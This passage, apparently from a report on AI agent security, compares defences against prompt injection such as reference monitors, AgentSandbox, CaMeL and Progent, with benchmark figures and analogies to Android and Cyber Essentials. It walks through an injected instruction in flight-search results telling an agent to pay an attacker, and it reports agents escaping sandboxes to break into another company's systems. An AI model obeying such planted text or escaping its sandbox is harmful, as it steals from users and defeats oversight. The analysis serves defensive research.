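A certificate covers only changes within its stated radius, and many changes that people barely notice are far larger. For example, if a CIFAR-10 picture is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 values from one extreme to the other. This change has an L2 size of about 9.8, which is 15 times the radius of 0.64 in the worked example. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which colour shifts reduced image classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, and notes that leading models are also vulnerable to rotated and shifted images.

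Real attackers can choose such changes freely. The researchers who projected stop signs onto a road didn't try to keep their alterations small. An attacker who poisons the training data or steals a password doesn't need to alter an image.

The class of attacks can also be too wide. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that had fooled their best model. From the answers, they estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of all the attacked images in the test, including those the model classified correctly. One image labelled as a horse, for example, no longer looked like one. A model that kept the original label for such an image would be scored as correct but be wrong. The study was small, but it suggests that a limit on pixel changes only roughly captures the real requirement that the answer stay the same as long as the picture shows the same thing.

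A guarantee with known limits is still useful to engineers. Suppose a hospital sorts scans with a model certified against small pixel changes. Its engineers can stop looking for patches against those changes, and they know that rotated scans need a separate check, such as a program that straightens them first. If the model had only passed tests, they couldn't be sure how it would handle either kind of change. Attackers also have to make larger changes to fool the certified model, and a radiologist looking at the same scan is more likely to notice those.

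The value of a certificate for tiny changes depends on whether something forces attackers to keep their changes small. At the hospital, the radiologist does this. On a website that screens uploaded photographs, users can freely crop, tilt or recolour a forbidden picture, so the certificate would stop few of them. A certificate can also duplicate a simpler control. If the hospital's scanner adds a cryptographic signature to each file, the system can reject any file altered on the way to the model, whatever the size of the change.

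Differential privacy has a more useful boundary than smoothing because it limits what the hospital releases, which the hospital controls. Smoothing's guarantee holds only if the attacker's changes to the image stay within an assumed limit. Differential privacy doesn't protect against a thief who copies the patient database, but the hospital can identify that gap in advance and restrict access to the database.

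## AI agents designed by security principles

No certificate covers a freely worded prompt injection, so some research teams have stopped trying to make the model immune to one. They assume that attacks on the model will sometimes succeed, and they design the rest of the agent so that a successful attack can do little damage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares this with the way an operating system controls which files an ordinary program can open, whatever the program requests.

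### The model as an untrusted component

In this design, the model proposes actions, and a reference monitor outside the model allows or refuses each one according to a policy. Narisetty and colleagues apply the three classic requirements for a reference monitor to agents: it must check every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough for people to verify. A large language model can't meet the last requirement, so using a second model as the monitor weakens the design. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, which attackers can search for.

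The monitor controls only what the agent does, such as opening files, running commands, contacting other computers or saving information for later. It doesn't stop the model from believing a lie or writing a bad summary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* doesn't count a forbidden action as a violation if the monitor blocks it, whatever led the model to request it. The same check therefore works against an outside attacker, a mistake by the model or a model that pursues the wrong goal.

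The agent's security depends on the parts that designers trust, which include the operating system, the monitor and the policy. An attacker who can edit the policy can get past the monitor without breaking it.

The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the defences that operate while an agent is running into three groups. Policy control restricts which actions the agent may take, information flow control restricts where data may go, and isolation keeps untrusted content away from the components that make important decisions. Most of the systems described below use more than one of these methods.

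### A travel booking with a hidden instruction

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, use the example of a person who asks an agent to arrange a five-day trip to Paris. The agent uses a flight search tool that an attacker has compromised. With some details added, an unprotected agent handles the request like this:

1. The user asks for the trip. The agent can use the person's payment card, passport details and e-mail account.
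2. The agent searches for flights.
3. The tool returns a list of flights, with a note telling the agent to pay $500 to the attacker's account.
4. The model reads the list and the note as one stream of text and treats the note as an instruction.
5. The model calls the payment tool, which sends the money because the agent has permission to make payments.
6. The agent books a real flight, and the user may not notice the extra payment.

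Suppose a protected agent starts with a policy for this task that lets it search for flights and pay up to $900 to an airline on an approved list, but forbids every other payment. The first four steps are the same, and the note misleads the model again. But when the model requests a payment to the attacker, the monitor blocks it because the account doesn't belong to an approved airline. The model receives an error message and continues with the booking.

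How much a policy protects the user depends heavily on its details. A policy that allowed any payment up to $900 would have let the $500 payment through. Even the stricter policy doesn't stop the compromised tool from hiding the cheapest flights, because it allows the agent to buy an expensive ticket from a real airline.

### AgentSandbox

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentSandbox to apply four principles explicitly: defence in depth, least privilege, complete mediation and psychological acceptability. It has five components:

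- The persistent agent is the user's long-term assistant. It stores the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services.
- The data minimizer decides which parts of the profile a task needs. For the Paris trip, it might release the user's name and travel dates.
- The ephemeral agent is a new copy of the model that handles one task and deals with outside services. AgentSandbox shuts it down afterwards, so an instruction planted in it can't affect the next task.
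- The I/O firewall checks everything that passes between the ephemeral agent and the outside world against fixed rules and an expected format.
- The response filter checks the ephemeral agent's results before the persistent agent uses them.

If a compromised hotel service asks for the user's social security number, the ephemeral agent can't reveal it, even if the request fools the model, because the data minimizer never supplied it. The protection against the $500 payment is less certain. In Zhang and colleagues' account, the firewall stops the note because it doesn't fit the expected format. But flight listings often contain free-text comments, and an instruction written in a comment would fit that format.

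AgentSandbox also has a policy engine, so that users don't have to write rules. The engine proposes a set of policies, runs tasks under them, scores the results for usefulness and privacy, and keeps the best set. Only the firewall works by fixed rules; the policies the engine adjusts are prompts for language models. In the published examples, one prompt has the data minimizer decide which tools to allow, and another has the ephemeral agent check its own actions for suspicious patterns. The model that reads the attacker's text therefore also judges whether its next action is safe, which a design that treats the model as untrusted is supposed to avoid.

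### What AgentSandbox achieved on AgentDojo

Zhang and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings: a bank, the workplace chat service Slack, a travel agency, and an office with e-mail, a calendar and files. The benchmark hides an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

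A low attack success rate on AgentDojo doesn't always mean an agent is secure. *AgentDojo* (2024) reports that attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time against GPT-4o and only 1.0% against Command-R+. But Command-R+ completed just 25.4% of users' tasks, compared with 69.0% for GPT-4o, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' tasks either. An attack can also fail by chance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that simulated a model completely under the attacker's control. Some attacks still didn't count as successful, for example because the agent hadn't yet retrieved the data the attacker wanted.

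The main comparison used GPT-4o and five rival set-ups. The figures below are averages over the four settings, calculated from the paper's table.

| Set-up | How it works | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Delimiting | Marks the user's request and tells the model to obey only that | 75.7% | 66.5% | 28.0% |
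| Repeat prompt | Repeats the user's request after each tool call | 85.7% | 68.3% | 27.3% |
| Tool filter | Asks a model to choose the necessary tools in advance and removes the rest | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| Injection detector | Stops the agent if a classifier detects an injection | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| AgentSandbox | Uses the five components above | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

The 58.84% given in the paper's text as the undefended attack success rate is actually the average utility under attack, apparently copied from the wrong column. With the correct rate, AgentSandbox cut successful attacks roughly tenfold, rather than nearly fourteenfold. In the bank and travel settings, no attack succeeded against the detector, while AgentSandbox let through 5.6% and 7.1%, so the text is also wrong to say that AgentSandbox had the lowest attack success rate in all four settings. The detector is still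 a much worse choice because it stopped most of the legitimate work.

Tool filter is a crude form of least privilege, and it accounts for most of the improvement that AgentSandbox achieved. It lowered attack success from 44.4% to 8.9% by removing unnecessary tools. AgentSandbox halved that rate and lost far less utility than Tool filter, since it can restrict how the agent uses a tool without removing it. Zhang and colleagues report results only for the five components together, so readers can't tell from the test which of them made the difference.

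In one AgentSandbox example, a user asks how much they spent in March 2022, and a transaction record contains an instruction to send money. The undefended agent sends $50. Under AgentSandbox, the policy forbids the payment tool, and the agent goes on to calculate the total. This is an easy case for least privilege because answering the question doesn't require a payment. If the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, the policy would have had to allow some payments and block others.

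All the attacks in the main comparison used one fixed template, called "Important message", which tells the agent to do the attacker's task first. Results on two smaller models were similar. None of the tests included an attacker who knew about AgentSandbox and could adapt the message to it. Because language models make several of AgentSandbox's decisions, the record of adaptive attacks described earlier is a reason to expect a rate above 4.3% against a determined attacker.

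### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in March 2025, leaves less to the models' judgement. It works in five steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If a step depends on untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model. That model has no tools and can only return an answer, such as a price.
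4. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy.

In the travel example, the planning model writes a program that searches for flights, finds the cheapest and pays the airline. It never receives the attacker's note, so the note can't add a payment to the program. The second model reads the note and may be manipulated by it, but has no way to send money.

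According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent using OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. A company would also have to rewrite its agent to use CaMeL.

Planning in advance works poorly for open-ended requests. If a user writes "do whatever Alice asks for in her e-mail", the planning model can't write the whole program because it hasn't seen the e-mail. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) also lists loss of flexibility as a weakness of designs that divide the work between models this way.

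An attacker can also supply false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an outside test of three versions of CaMeL, using GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo. Ordinary injected instructions almost never worked, even without a defence. Attacks through data were much more effective:

| CaMeL version | What it tracks | Success of data attacks |
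|---|---|---|
| Normal | Where each value came from | 23.1% |
| Strict | The source of each value, and the effect of untrusted data on the agent's decisions | 0% |

The third version separated the models but didn't track data. Between 22.2% and 50.0% of the data attacks succeeded against it and the other defences in the test.

The normal and strict versions differ in how they handle what security researchers call implicit flows. Suppose the program contains the rule "if the hotel's page lists a free room, pay the deposit". The user chose the hotel and the deposit, so both values are trusted, but whoever controls the page decides whether the payment happens. Normal tracking checks only the two values, while strict tracking also treats the decision to pay as untrusted. Strict tracking can therefore block an ordinary booking, since almost every booking depends on what some website reports about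 availability.

### Progent and programmable permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a checkpoint between the agent and its tools without changing the agent's design. The checkpoint enforces a policy, which is a list of rules about tool names and the details of each call. For example, a rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, which is a fail-safe default.

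A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, Alice asks her agent to carry out the tasks in an e-mail:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail.
2. The e-mail asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Alice's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools to read e-mail, look up Slack details and send Slack messages. This gives the agent more power, so somebody has to approve it.
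3. The agent looks up Alice's Slack name. The model proposes limiting Slack messages to her, and Progent accepts this automatically because it only removes permissions.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model that writes the policies, it may propose adding a tool for sending e-mail. Progent again asks for approval, which the approver can refuse.

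A program called an SMT solver, which can prove statements about logical rules, compares the old and new policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent can accept a new policy *P*′ automatically if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that *P*′ allows nothing that *P* didn't already allow. However many automatic changes follow, the agent can never do more than the last approved policy allowed. An update that removes one permission and adds another has to require approval too, or an attacker could exchange a harmless permission for a harmful one.

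The guarantee depends on the person or program that approves the additions. In step 2, the legitimate request for more tools came from an e-mail, just as the attack did in step 4. Someone who approves everything will approve the attack. Progent can also reject or approve all additions automatically, but rejecting them all would have made Alice's task impossible, and approving them all removes the guarantee.

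Only 6% of policy updates in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo test needed approval. That is little work for one task, but at the same rate, a company whose agents make 5,000 updates a day would have to review 300 of them, which would take two and a half hours at 30 seconds each.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. AgentSandbox reduced it from 39.9% to 3.8% when Zhang and colleagues' results are converted to the same scale. The percentages in their table fit a total of 629 attacks, of which 251 succeeded without a defence and 24 succeeded against AgentSandbox. The identical starting rates suggest that both teams ran the same attacks, and Progent did better on them.

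Other researchers have since tested Progent. *Bounded Agents*, which presents a rival system, tested both with handwritten policies and reported no successful attacks on either. Under attack, the agent with Progent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks, about the same as with the rival. The result is more credible because it comes from competitors, who have little reason to favor Progent. But because the policies were handwritten, the test left out the hardest part of the problem, which is getting a model to write them.

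The small adaptive test by Narisetty and colleagues, described earlier, also failed to defeat Progent. Neither test reproduces the conditions under which Nasr and colleagues broke twelve other defences.

### Writing the policy

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a software developer who tells an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". (GitLab is a website where developers share code and track problems.) A good policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and forbids everything else on the site. The developer then asks for a summary of the same issue. For this task the agent doesn't need to write anything on the site, but it may need to read another issue that the first one refers to and include it in the summary.

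The agent has to learn this from text that strangers can edit. If it restarts with an empty memory and a new policy, the earlier text can't mislead it, but it loses everything it has learned. If it keeps its memory, whatever writes the next policy may read an attacker's instruction along with the legitimate reference.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a formal policy as correct if it allows exactly the actions that the ordinary-language instructions allow, in every situation the agent can reach. Attackers can exploit a policy that allows more than this, while an overly strict policy blocks legitimate work.

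This definition is hard to apply because ordinary language is ambiguous. A traveller who asks for "a nice hotel, not too expensive" hasn't said whether the agent may spend $250 a night. If a company forbids its agents to share "sensitive data", somebody has to decide whether that includes a customer's delivery address before there is anything to compare *P* with.

Even when people agree on the terms, no program can fully check a policy against a sentence in English. A language model can compare them, but it may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the policy. The paper therefore proposes research on restricted forms of English and of the policy language, which would make the comparison more reliable. It also proposes research on translators that, unlike any current system, have a known limit on how far a policy can differ from its instructions.

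Vague requests are especially difficult to handle and the easiest to attack. "Deal with my bills" gives the model and the policy writer much less to work from than a request to pay $40 to a named person. *AutoDojo* (2026) presents a benchmark that generates new attacks instead of using AgentDojo's fixed ones. In its banking tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user's request was fully specified and 66.7% of the time when it left the choice of actions to the agent.

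The policy also has to control actions at a level where rules make sense. An agent that operates a browser moves a pointer and presses keys, but a rule against clicking on a certain part of the screen is useless if the website moves its buttons. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website. Those messages show whether the agent is about to post a comment or delete a project, regardless of where it clicked.

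Users could write the policies themselves, but few will want to do much of that work. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users influence an agent's permissions. They checked whether each system requires little work from the user, gives its policies a formal basis, and enforces them without depending on a model's judgement. They conclude that no system fully achieves all three, although their own lists include one, FORGE, under each criterion. None of the 21 has a proof that its enforcement software works correctly.

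They also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most asked the user to approve actions one at a time, and people who receive too many requests tend to approve more than they should. The main alternative was to let a language model do the approving. Claude's chatbot once created an e-mail draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. They found no way to set permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

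### Labels that spread to everything

Permission to read a passport number doesn't limit what the agent may do with it afterwards. Information flow control is meant to set such limits by labelling data and enforcing rules about where data with each label may go. In the travel example, the passport number could be labelled "private", so the agent may send it only to the airline. Text from a hotel's website could be labelled "untrusted", so it may not determine who receives a payment.

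The difficulty begins when a model reads both. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its answer came from which source, so the safe rule is to give the answer every label that its inputs had:

*L*(answer) = *L*(input 1) ∪ *L*(input 2) ∪ … ∪ *L*(input *n*)

Suppose the model reads the passport number and the hotel's page, then writes "The hotel is near the station". The sentence contains nothing private, but it receives both the private and untrusted labels, so the agent can't send it to a friend who is joining the trip. If the model uses this sentence in its next step, the result receives both labels too. After a few steps, nearly everything has both labels, and they no longer help to distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

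The paper suggests three directions for research. One is to estimate how much of each source an answer contains, so that a slight trace doesn't count as much as a copied passport number. Another is to remove an input and see whether the agent behaves the same way. If it would pay the airline the same amount without the hotel's page, the page probably didn't influence the payment. The third is to trace how information moves inside the model. CaMeL avoids much of the problem by keeping separate values outside the planning model, but this makes it less flexible, as described above.

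Labels can be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues note that most systems trust whatever the user types. If an attacker persuades the user to paste in a paragraph from a website, the system will label the attacker's text as trusted. FIDES, another system that uses labels, treats data with a missing label as trusted, which is the reverse of a fail-safe default.

### What protection costs in lost work

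Strict controls can stop an agent from doing useful things. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that allowed payments only to approved recipients. In a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway reduced utility from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. The test contained very few distinct tasks, so the size of the drop means little, but the cause is realistic because most people occasionally pay someone for the first time.

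Filters can reduce utility even more than reference monitors do. *AutoDojo* reports that PIGuard, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke, lowered the utility of the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro from 89.5% to 54.4%.

Designers can recover some of the loss by allowing exceptions. They might let the agent release a particular piece of private data, such as a passport number that the airline needs, or treat a particular untrusted document as reliable for one purpose. Attackers can try to exploit each exception. A digital signature can help determine which documents qualify, since it shows that a tool's instructions came from the company that made it, but it doesn't show that the instructions are safe.

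Designers can also choose a less flexible agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes seven ways agents differ, including how many tools they have, how long they remember things and who decides the order of their steps. More flexible agents can generally be attacked in more ways. A travel company whose agent always follows the same five steps can write one policy and test it thoroughly, but the agent couldn't handle customer requests that don't fit those steps.

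### The case for relying on better models

New models resist many of the attacks that these systems were built to stop. In the outside test of CaMeL, injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 with no added defence. *aiAuthZ* reports that two undefended 2026 models each resisted all 20 attacks. Its gateway therefore reduced utility without lowering the measured attack rate, and the paper calls this a net cost.

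A simple calculation shows when the cost is worthwhile. Let *u* be the share of legitimate tasks that fail because of the protection, *p* the share of tasks in which somebody attempts an attack, and *s* the attack success rate without protection. If the protection stops every attack, it is worth having when one successful attack does more harm than

*u* / (*p* × *s*)

failed tasks. Suppose the protection costs seven percentage points of utility, as CaMeL did with o3, and attackers target one task in 1,000. If 0.2% of attacks succeed, a single breach has to be as bad as 35,000 failed tasks. For an agent that recommends restaurants, that is hard to imagine. If 20% of attacks succeed, the figure falls to 350, and for an agent that can empty a bank account the protection is clearly worthwhile.

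People who favour improving the models can also point out that models understand context. A capable model might recognise, as a person might, that a first payment to a new plumber is reasonable after a burst pipe. A fixed list of approved recipients would block that payment, but would allow one to a fraudulent company that somebody had added by mistake.

The weakness here is the value of *s*. The very low rates come from fixed attacks that were public long before these models came out. No fixed attack succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro protected by PIGuard, but *AutoDojo*'s generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time. GPT-5.2 ignored almost every injected instruction, but attacks through false data often worked. When none of 20 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

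The models in the *aiAuthZ* test were also less resistant than an attack success rate of zero suggests. They made seven tool calls that served the attacker, and the gateway blocked all of them.

Critics of reference monitors also argue that a sufficiently capable agent will find a way around any monitor. This argument became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the sandboxes didn't apply the principles fully. They blocked direct connections to the internet, but let the agents reach it through a shared service for downloading software. This is a fair account of what went wrong, but every barrier that failed had a gap, and the next design may have one too. The reply would be more convincing if somebody had built a barrier without gaps and shown that capable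 agents couldn't escape it.

Removing a permission from a monitor's policy can't make any other forbidden action possible, as long as the monitor works correctly and the meaning of the rules stays the same. Retraining a model gives no such assurance, because a model that has learned to refuse one kind of request may start to accept another, and developers can find out only by testing it again. People can also read a policy and see why the monitor refused a payment.

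### Using both

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends combining the two approaches. The model interprets what people mean and plans, while software outside it decides which actions are allowed. CaMeL already works this way. Anthropic's Claude Code combines a model that assesses actions with permission rules and an optional sandbox.

Combining the two protections makes sense because they fail in different situations. Suppose that of 1,000 malicious flight listings, 750 contain instructions for something the policy forbids, such as paying a stranger, and 250 contain instructions for something it allows, such as buying an overpriced ticket from a real airline. Assume the model ignores 98% of each kind.

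| Protection | Forbidden requests that succeed | Allowed requests that succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Monitor only | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Resistant model only | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In this example, the model stops more attacks than the monitor. But the 15 forbidden requests that get past the model could include the most harmful ones, since only the monitor limits the amount and recipient of a payment. An attacker who knows about the monitor would instead send 1,000 requests that the policy allows. About 20 of those would succeed, with or without the monitor. The monitor would still prevent any single payment above $900 and any payment to a stranger.

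The travel company can therefore base the policy on how much harm it could tolerate if the model failed completely. It might let the agent choose restaurants freely but limit each ticket to $900, cap the trip's total cost and ask the customer to confirm any new recipient. The customer would occasionally have to answer a question, but only about payments that could do real damage.

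## Evidence from deployed software and AI incidents

Benchmarks measure how well a design withstands researchers' attacks, but they can't show whether the companies that adopt it suffer fewer breaches. The case for guiding principles relies partly on an analogy with ordinary software, which has a much longer security record than AI and became safer when developers changed how they designed programs instead of only patching them.

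### Memory flaws in Android

One of the best-documented examples is Android, Google's operating system for phones. A bug in a C or C++ program can let it read or write memory it shouldn't, and an attacker who exploits the bug can often take over the program. Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Kotlin and Rust, prevent these bugs through automatic checks. Around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in these languages but left most of the old code unchanged.

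Google (2022) reported 223 memory-safety flaws in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022. Google (2024) projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 reported by September. The counts come from Android's security bulletin, which includes critical and high-severity flaws that outsiders report for a reward and flaws that Google's staff report. Dividing each count by the published percentage of flaws that involve memory safety gives a rough total for all flaws in the bulletin.

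| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all flaws | Implied total | Implied other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | 293 | 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | 236 | 151 |
| 2024 (projected) | 36 | 24% | 150 | 114 |

Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, puts the share below 20% for 2025.

Memory-safety flaws fell by 84% in five years, but the total fell by only about half because Google reported more flaws of other kinds. Google explains that apps mostly interact with the parts of Android written in Java, where the typical flaw is a logic error that gives an attacker limited access. Memory-safety flaws are usually more severe, and in 2022 they made up 36% of the flaws in the bulletin but 86% of those with the highest severity rating. The change therefore made Android safer even in the years when the total barely moved. But some people who hunt for flaws may have switched to other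 kinds as memory-safety flaws became harder to find, and we can't tell from the counts how many did.

The bulletin also counts discovered flaws, not attacks. The number of memory-safety flaws rose slightly in 2023, which Google attributes to an unusually high number of reports. During the same years, the company added stronger memory protections to its phones and tested its old code more heavily. These tools could have lowered the count by preventing flaws or raised it by revealing them. Google concedes that correlation doesn't prove causation, but says that other projects, which it doesn't name, used the same tools without a similar change in their mix of flaws.

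A comparison within Android is stronger evidence, because one company developed both kinds of code. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated. In 2022 Google gave a similar density for "many" C and C++ components, such as those for media and Bluetooth, and these may be worse than average. People have also had less time to search the Rust code. But even if they had missed nine out of every ten flaws, the density would be 2 per million lines, 500 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

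### How much of the decline came from patching

Google considers three older approaches insufficient: patching flaws after someone reports them, adding protections that make flaws harder to exploit, and searching for flaws with automated tools. However, its explanation for the rapid decline depends on people continuing to find and fix flaws in the old code.

The explanation starts from the observation that most flaws are in new or recently changed code. If λ is the average time a flaw survives before somebody removes it, the share of flaws left after *t* years is:

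e^(−*t*/λ)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, new code has about 7.4 (e²) times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A 2022 study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which give a ratio of 3.4. The number of flaws therefore falls quickly once developers stop adding new ones, even if nobody rewrites the old code.

Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, developers add 400 a year, and patching removes each flaw after 2.5 years on average. The total stays at 1,000 because patching also removes 400 a year.

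| New flaws each year | Left after five years, with patching | Left after five years, without patching |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 200 | 568 | 2,000 |
| 0 | 135 | 1,000 |

Patching alone or a new design alone leaves the system with 1,000 flaws, while combining them reduces the number to 135. Android's record is good evidence that developers should change the design of new code, but not that they can stop patching old code.

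Android also kept its other protections. The one potential flaw in its Rust code was a buffer overflow that never reached a public release. Vander Stoep says a hardened memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, would have stopped attackers from exploiting it. Not every Android device uses that allocator, so Google is still working with phone makers to require it.

### Why developers could design these flaws out

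Several features made memory-safety flaws suitable for this treatment. Language models lack most of these features, although the software around a model can have some.

| Feature | Memory-safety flaws | Harmful instructions that a model follows | Actions that an agent may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact definition | The program uses memory it has no right to use | None that everyone accepts | The policy allows the action or it doesn't |
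| Automatic check | Language tools and the running program | Tests on examples | A reference monitor |
| Visible exceptions | Marked blocks of code | None | Exceptions written into the policy |
| Gradual change | New code can work with old code | Retraining can change any behaviour | Developers can restrict one tool at a time |

The exact definition of memory safety matters most. A memory-safe language prevents the same mistakes whatever the input, so it doesn't have to detect an attack or infer the attacker's goal. Google says this lets developers make strong claims about what a program can and cannot do without relying on its past record. Nobody can make a similar claim about a model, because whether it should follow an instruction in an e-mail depends on what the user wanted.

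Memory-safe languages also confine the code they can't verify to places where people can check it. An operating system needs some of this code, for example to control hardware. In Rust, developers put it in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. The software for one short-range radio system had only two such blocks, and developers reviewing them found a possible timing error and guarded against it. Automatic checks have already excluded a whole kind of mistake from the other 96% of Android's Rust code, but AI models have no equivalent of this checked code.

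An agent's permissions are more like memory, because a reference monitor can check them exactly, but somebody has to write a policy for each task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts this with Android, where an app usually has a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can request suitable permissions before the user installs it. No developer can do this for an agent, because the user describes a new task each time and the details may change along the way. Kim and colleagues similarly note that programmers largely decide in advance what steps traditional software will take, while an agent can choose its steps according to what it reads.

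Web browsers are a closer comparison to agents because they regularly load new code from strangers. They manage the risk by checking which site the code came from and restricting what it can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that agents have no dependable form of either protection.

Even an exact rule may leave attackers another route. Many processors can prevent a program from running anything stored in memory that it can also write to. This stops attackers from running new code inserted through a buffer overflow, but they learned to assemble harmful programs from pieces of code already in memory. The rule still blocked the original method, and security engineers continue to rely on it.

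Another difference is the effect on productivity. Vander Stoep reports that Android's developers had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes. Managers therefore had a reason to adopt Rust besides security. The protections for agents described earlier, however, usually make the agent slower or less useful, so companies may adopt them more slowly, even if they work just as well.

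### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme provides evidence about whole organisations. Since 2014 it has certified those with five controls in place: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection, and security updates. For the basic certificate, organisations assess themselves and an assessor verifies their answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

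The scheme mixes design with patching. It limits users to the applications and computers they need, which is a version of least privilege, and its rule on security updates is patching. Good results for the scheme as a whole therefore couldn't show which of the two had helped.

Officials usually cite insurance claims as evidence that the scheme works, and the published figure has grown:

- In the NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022), certified small and medium-sized businesses were 60% less likely to need to claim.
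- Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites 80% fewer claims in 2022 than among uncertified organisations with the same policy.
- Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), gives 92% and attributes it to the company that provides free insurance with the certificate.

In an October 2024 speech, a UK minister said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security, and cited the 92% figure. The government's February 2026 press release, *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, repeats the figure for the previous year and adds "proving it works".

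Neither Anne W's article nor the press release gives the number of policies or claims, and a few claims could change the result considerably. If 1,000 certified organisations made one claim and 1,000 uncertified ones made 12, the reduction would be 92%. A second claim from the certified group would lower it to 83%. Anne W says the basic controls haven't changed since the scheme began, so the rise from 60% to 92% may reflect chance or a change in who held the insurance.

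The biggest problem is that careful organisations are more likely to seek certification. Most certified organisations told Pye Tait Consulting that they would probably have adopted the controls anyway. The evaluators suggest these organisations may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure", though the organisations may also have been overconfident.

Suppose careful organisations have a 2% yearly chance of a breach and careless ones 10%, and the certificate makes no difference to either. If 90% of certified organisations are careful but only 20% of uncertified ones are, the yearly rates are:

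- certified: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%
- uncertified: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

The certified group has 67% fewer breaches, although the certificate did nothing.

Claims may also differ for reasons unrelated to breaches. The free policy covers up to £25,000 and is available only to organisations with a yearly turnover below £20 million. Some holders told the evaluators that they already had better insurance, so they might claim on that instead, and others may forget they have the free policy. An uncertified organisation has presumably chosen its policy and is more likely to use it. In the example above, where the certificate has no effect, certified organisations would make 92% fewer claims if every uncertified organisation with a breach claimed but only a quarter of the certified ones did.

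The scheme may still be useful. The example assumes strong sorting, and few people would expect firewalls and prompt updates to have no effect. A 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, which Pye Tait Consulting cites, found that the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities it considered. But the insurance figure can't separate the effect of the controls from the differences between the organisations.

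The government can't easily check the 92% figure against breaches. In a parliamentary answer in December 2025, Narayan (2025) cited it as grounds for confidence in the controls, but said the government held no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the previous year. There were 54,678 live certificates two months earlier, so matching them with incident reports could produce a useful dataset if officials also knew how many uncertified organisations had incidents.

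Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. It mostly asked about knowledge and confidence, because breaches are infrequent and organisations may not disclose them. Among certificate holders, 91% said the scheme had made them more confident they were protected from common attacks. Uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own security, which the evaluators took as a sign of overconfidence.

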